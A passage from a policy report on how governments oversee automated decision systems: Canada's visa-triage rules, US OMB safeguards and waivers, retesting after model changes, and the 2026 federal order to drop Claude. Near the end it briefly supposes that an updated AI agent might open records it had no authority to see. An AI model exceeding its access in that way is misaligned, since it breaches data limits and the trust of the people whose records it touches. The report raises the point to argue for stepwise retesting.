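It is less clear whether the duty covers routine retraining. A new decision tree has the same function as the old one and applies to the same visas, but it may send thousands of people to a different tier. A full questionnaire every three months would be excessive. IRCC could instead compare the old and new trees on past applications, as ICE could have done with its scoring changes. It could then reassess the system if many people change tier, or if most of those who do share a nationality.

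A duty triggered by changes to the system also fails to cover changes in the law. It would not have applied to Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, which began when parliament amended a statute and nobody altered the software. The Directive does require regular checks that outcomes comply with legislation, and these might catch such a fault, though perhaps only after months of wrong decisions.

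The latest amendments took effect on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises their aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. It gives no deadline for existing systems. The assessment questionnaire now covers systems and their impacts in more detail and gives departments more space to explain their answers.

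The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use these records to find and correct faults. At Levels I and II, software could still decide alone, but staff would be able to override it and would take part in quality assurance. An assistant deputy minister would have to approve even low-impact systems.

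The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by their use instead of adding up a score. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that helps authorities examine visa applications, although some minor supporting tasks are exempt. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to monitor their performance, keep logs, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee them, and suspend any system that appears to threaten people's rights. For most listed uses, they will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand and update the assessment if circumstances change. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that June. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include visa triage, and from 2 August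 2028 for systems built into products.

### What applicants make of it

IRCC's published assessment is meant to make the system understandable to the public. In September 2025, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration to find out how applicants understood the process. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then read the posts in the three topics specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts.

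In the first topic, people tried to work out why IRCC had refused them. One user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay, but the officer refused the visa, partly because of insufficient finances. Other users advised people to show that they owned property or had a job to return to.

The second topic was waiting. One applicant had seen the official processing time rise from around 210 days to more than 390, while another had just received an answer after 270. A pregnant user wanted her parents with her for the birth but feared that another refusal would harm their chances later. The third topic was tactics, such as how much money to show, whether to apply with their families, and whether an American visa would help.

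The researchers conclude that IRCC's accountability works mainly for auditors and other officials. Applicants cannot see the decision tree, so its readability does not help them. The assessment treats the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but a delayed visa can make an applicant miss a wedding or a birth, which a later approval cannot reverse.

The posts are much weaker evidence about the software. The researchers did not treat them as representative of applicants, and they could not recover posts that users or moderators had deleted. They also could not tell which tier an application had been in, so the delays may have had causes other than the software. Posters rarely described the algorithm. Publishing the triage rules would not have given the refused transit passenger the better explanation they needed from the officer.

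Some complaints about refusals involve a different tool, Chinook, which IRCC has used since 2018 to show officers condensed versions of applications. Lawyers and advocates say that it encourages officers to skim files and issue generic refusals. IRCC responds that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. The Directive may still apply, because it defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

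### Can triage disadvantage people without refusing them?

IRCC says the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal, and nothing in the published documents contradicts this. This safeguard is valuable because an officer can still approve a simple application that the software wrongly treats as complex. HMRC's travel matching, by contrast, cost families money before anyone had checked their payroll records.

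Triage can still create unequal results. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, and without the software officers would refuse 10% of each group on eligibility grounds. If the software automatically finds more of group A eligible, and officers still refuse 10% of the people they assess, group A will have fewer refusals.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically found eligible | 600 | 200 |
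| Assessed by an officer | 400 | 800 |
| Refused on eligibility grounds | 40 | 80 |

Officers refuse fewer people in both groups than before, when they would have refused 100 in each. But applicants in group B are now twice as likely to be refused as those in group A, even though the software has refused nobody and the officers treat both groups alike.

A rule that favours people with a recent Canadian visa could disadvantage applicants from countries where Canada has refused many visas, because they are less likely to have one, whatever their own circumstances. According to Das and colleagues, IRCC's assessment mentions testing for gender bias but does not properly address nationality or wealth. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that Britain's Home Office suspended its own visa algorithm after critics accused it of "entrenched racism" for treating nationality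 as a risk factor.

The effect on waiting times depends on what IRCC does with the time it saves. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to assess eligibility and 5 minutes to check admissibility. A hundred applications then take 2,500 minutes. If the software settles eligibility for 40 of them, the total falls to

40 × 5 + 60 × 25 = 1,700 minutes

If IRCC spends the 800 minutes saved on the other 60 applications, everyone gets an answer sooner. If it cuts staff time by the same amount instead, those 60 people gain nothing, and they may wait longer if officers process the routine files first. Das and colleagues argue that triage mainly speeds up cases that were already simple. That is plausible, but they did not have waiting times for each tier.

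An IRCC officer already makes every final decision, but this does not prevent unequal access to the routine tier or long waits outside it. Critics often ask for more human judgement. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026), for example, cites immigration errors as a warning of what can happen without it. To show whether access is unequal or waits are long, IRCC would have to publish waiting times and refusal rates by tier and nationality. It would also need to check a random sample of routine applications, because a lower refusal rate in that tier could simply mean that its applicants were better qualified.

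## US federal agencies: waivers and replaced language models

Canadian departments must reassess their software when they change its functions or scope. US federal agencies have a similar duty for AI, but many now use language models that an outside supplier can change. A more abrupt change came in February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using models from one supplier, Anthropic.

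The main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually cited by its number, M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025 and kept many of its safeguards. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that OMB dropped the duties to notify the public in plain language and to let people opt out of some AI decisions. Agencies must follow the memorandum, but it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system can't sue to enforce it.

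### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including deciding who gets or keeps a federal benefit, detecting benefit fraud, and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals in immigration and detention cases. An agency can treat one of these uses as not high-impact if an official explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Having a person approve the output does not by itself remove a system from the category. This rule is sensible because Polish caseworkers rarely corrected the profiles their software proposed.

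The definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. ICE's detention tool was software of this kind, so removing "release" from its recommendations would not have triggered any of OMB's safeguards, even though detention is on the list of high-impact uses. The safeguards also would not apply if a federal agency's hand-written code repeated the Australian or Medicaid faults. Although OMB's rules cover the newest systems, they therefore exclude many of the older ones that decide the most cases.

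### Seven safeguards and how to waive them

An agency with a high-impact system must:

- test it before use;
- write an impact assessment, get it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- keep monitoring it for harm and for changes;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
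- offer the people affected a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Under M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact systems into compliance, and then had to stop using any that did not comply. The memo exempts small, temporary pilots that the chief AI officer has certified, but it has no procedure for extending the deadline.

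The chief AI officer can also waive a required safeguard for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in writing and conclude that following the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision and must recertify each waiver every year. The agency has to tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its reasons. If an agency keeps systems secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires it to publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

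On paper, the waiver rules come close to providing the public list of exceptions that Coglianese and colleagues wanted. Their weakness is that the chief AI officer, who decides whether a safeguard is too much of an impediment, also has the job of speeding up adoption. M-25-21 directs the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals.

FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has given its officer a broader power, under a directive in effect since September, to waive any of the directive's requirements, including a ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions presumably still apply to waivers of the seven safeguards. But the surveillance ban is not one of the seven, so DHS may not have to publish a waiver of it. Tom Bowman of the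 Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires.

### Few waivers, several reclassifications

Fifty-six agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). No reliable government-wide count of waivers exists. The best evidence comes from *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April deadline. Most inventories did not mention waivers, and the article describes only one waiver.

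The Energy Department waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, although it had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant that it did not need a waiver. According to Langevin, the Labor Department stated in its compliance plan that it expected to grant no waivers. DHS had not disclosed whether it had any.

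The small number does not mean that everyone complied.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Reported on all the safeguards; had retired four other uses or moved them back to development |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; had paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Said that safeguards were in place, but had not finished the independent review or the monitoring rules |
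| State | 2, plus a retired pilot | Gave no information about an appeal process for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement; reclassified another system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None deployed after reclassification | Reclassified both deployed uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Not updated | Had posted no new inventory |

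Reclassifying a system is easier than waiving a safeguard, because it removes all seven safeguards at once and needs no annual renewal. The Energy Department may well have been right about Copilot, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But an agency under pressure will be tempted to interpret "principal" narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, said AI tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Agencies could settle such disputes with the comparison ICE could have made, in which officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's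 output.

### Why staff knowledge goes out of date

People who use the same software every day learn where it goes wrong. What they learn about hand-written rules stays true until somebody at the agency changes the code, but the supplier of a language model may replace it with a new version without changing the screen that staff see. The agency is then left with prompts (its written instructions to the model), staff guidance and a list of known errors that were all written for the old version.

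Suppose Marta's agency uses a language model to summarise tenants' letters. Staff have learned that it often leaves out the date when someone moved out, so they check the letter itself for it. The supplier then releases a version that includes the date but sometimes leaves out a sentence about hardship. Nobody checks for that omission, so if the summary leaves out Marta's rent arrears, a caseworker who doesn't know about them will not consider waiving the €120 cut.

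The agency has kept 500 past letters with summaries that staff have checked, and it runs both versions on them. We assume staff catch 80% of errors of the kinds they know about and 20% of other errors.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summaries | 480 | 485 |
| Errors of a familiar kind | 20 | 2 |
| Errors of an unfamiliar kind | 0 | 13 |
| Errors that staff would miss | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 2 × 0.2 + 13 × 0.8 = 10.8 |

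The new version makes a quarter fewer errors, but staff miss almost three times as many, so uncaught errors in 100,000 letters would rise from 800 to 2,160. The agency's decisions would get worse even though the supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement.

The agency can still adopt the new version. If it updates the guidance first and staff learn to catch 80% of the new errors too, they will miss only 3 of the 15, fewer than before.

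### Controlling the change

To make this comparison, the agency has to know which version it is using and when that version will change. Version control means recording the exact model, prompt and settings used for each output. It works best if the contract lets the agency stay on one version until it has tested the next.

The saved cases should include rare situations and past mistakes, since a random selection will contain few of either. A language model can give different answers to the same letter on different days. Running the old version twice shows how much of the difference between versions comes from this variation.

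Even a good set of saved cases can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of affecting at least one of 500 saved letters. A staged release gives the agency another opportunity to find it. If the new version first summarises 5,000 incoming letters while staff still read the originals in full, that chance rises to about 99%. Someone still has to notice the fault and report it to whoever controls the release.

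If the new version turns out worse, the agency can return to the old one, provided the supplier still offers it and the agency has kept the matching prompts and guidance. The agency also needs to correct the decisions staff made in the meantime, using the version records to identify which files to reopen. It can't assume these records will exist. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, describes new guidance on which AI materials agencies have to preserve. An agency that wants to trace a faulty version should therefore decide in advance to keep its prompts and outputs.

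M-25-21 requires an agency without access to a model's code to test the model by other means, such as sending it queries and studying the answers. The agency's monitoring must be able to detect changes to a system after launch, and its impact assessment must state how it will reassess the system after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as a change that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier tests, training or documents misleading. But an agency can often tell whether a change is significant only by testing the system, so it needs to run a quick test after every update and a full reassessment only when the results differ. On its inventory form, OMB asks who supplied a system but not which version of the model it uses.

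### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, for reasons unrelated to its performance. Anthropic and the Defense Department had been negotiating over the model, but the talks broke down over safeguards against its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Defense Department (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk.

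Agencies interpreted the timetable differently. This table draws on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and a Reuters report by Satter and Rozen.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Response |
|---|---|---|
| State | StateChat, an internal chatbot for summarising, drafting and translating | Switched it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and began testing xAI's Grok |
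| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Access for staff across the department | Disabled it temporarily and told divisions to identify alternatives |
| OPM | Early trial for summarising, drafting and decision support | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
| NASA | One chatbot in a pilot and another in planning | Began a review and promised to meet the six-month deadline |
| International Trade Administration | Planned reports and data analysis | Stopped |

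The State Department could switch quickly because it had designed StateChat to work with several models. Such a design keeps a service running, but the new model may handle the same prompt differently.

There is little public evidence of retesting. The Treasury said its migration had "proceeded easily", and OPM said its functions should not suffer because it had barely started using the tool. Both statements are about continuity of service, and neither agency gave results comparing the old and new models. FedScoop reported no breakdowns in its account from the first days after the order. But a chatbot can keep answering every question even if its summaries have started to omit something, so the absence of reported failures means little without a comparison.

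Before an agency can replace a model, it has to find out which of its systems use it. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. Agencies also get Claude through other companies, including Palantir, Amazon and Google. The cybersecurity centre at Veterans Affairs, for example, had a tool from Andesite AI that accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud service. HHS told its divisions to start by listing the systems that depended on Anthropic. That list would have been just as useful for an ordinary update.

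### Where the order stands

Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 27 August she permanently barred the administration from enforcing them (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it proper notice. But she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and its claims against agencies that had not acted on the ban or had taken only interim steps (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026).

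The Defense Department is in a different position because it had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a separate rule. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

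By October, other parts of the government were again arranging deals for Claude. HHS planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition so that staff could keep using Claude after a discount deal expired (Bruce, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which negotiates technology deals for other agencies, had backed the order in its official statement. On 27 October, it announced a new agreement that gives agencies 40% off Claude's usage prices (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

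An agency that returned to Claude might not get the model it had given up. NASA's inventory had listed Claude Sonnet 3.5 for both its chatbots. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic added Fable 5.1, a newer model, to its government platform in September. Returning to a familiar supplier is still a model change, and error lists from February could be as misleading as those for a competitor's product.

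These agencies could not return to an earlier version of the model, the usual fix for a bad update, because the order covered every version. They could have prepared by running their saved cases on a second supplier's model whenever they retested the first, and by keeping separate prompts and guidance for it. This costs money, and the replacement may never be needed. It is probably worth the money for systems that affect people's benefits or liberty, and excessive for a chatbot that edits memos.

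### Drafting tools and decisions about people

Most of the known uses of Claude were closer to the memo chatbot. FedScoop reported that Commerce Department staff used it for analytical reports, an Energy Department laboratory was trying it for coding, and Customs and Border Protection used it, among other models, to summarise documents. The order was therefore a fairly mild test, because an employee can rewrite a bad first draft, whereas someone who wrongly loses a benefit may not know that a model was involved.

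Under OMB's reporting instructions, agencies may report common tasks collectively, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code. They must still report each high-impact use individually. Collective reporting saves a great deal of paperwork, but whether a tool is reported individually depends heavily on how the agency describes it.

A summary can affect someone's entitlement without recommending anything. If a disability examiner reads a summary instead of the medical file, a missing sentence about depression could decide the claim. A similar omission would matter much less in a policy report summarised for a manager. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision, but its list of presumed high-impact uses has no similar entry for summaries. If the person deciding no longer reads the original,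 the agency should retest the summariser as thoroughly as it would a system that recommends decisions.

Code is different because the agency can test the finished program. If engineers use a language model to write a benefit calculation, the agency can run the program on cases with known answers, whichever model wrote it. Replacing the model doesn't change code that is already in use.

### Supervising AI agents

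Retesting is harder when a language model takes actions as well as writing text. An AI agent might search several databases, request a missing document and update a claimant's record. To retest it, the agency needs a copy of those databases as well as the claimant's letter. It also has to check each step, because a new version might reach the right answer by opening records it had no authority to see.

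Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants in AI-related jobs. They found that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, while AI agents need continuous supervision by people who understand both the rules and the daily work. M-25-21 has elements of both approaches, since it requires monitoring after launch but much of the scrutiny comes in an assessment the agency completes beforehand.

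Continuous supervision also needs staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called the practice "untenable" in October 2026 because of cuts. Under OMB's rules, an agency that cannot provide suitable oversight of a high-impact system must stop using it or obtain a waiver. A staff shortage might justify a waiver as an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but the agency would have to publish that reason. If it instead reclassified the system as not high-impact, the oversight requirement would no longer apply.
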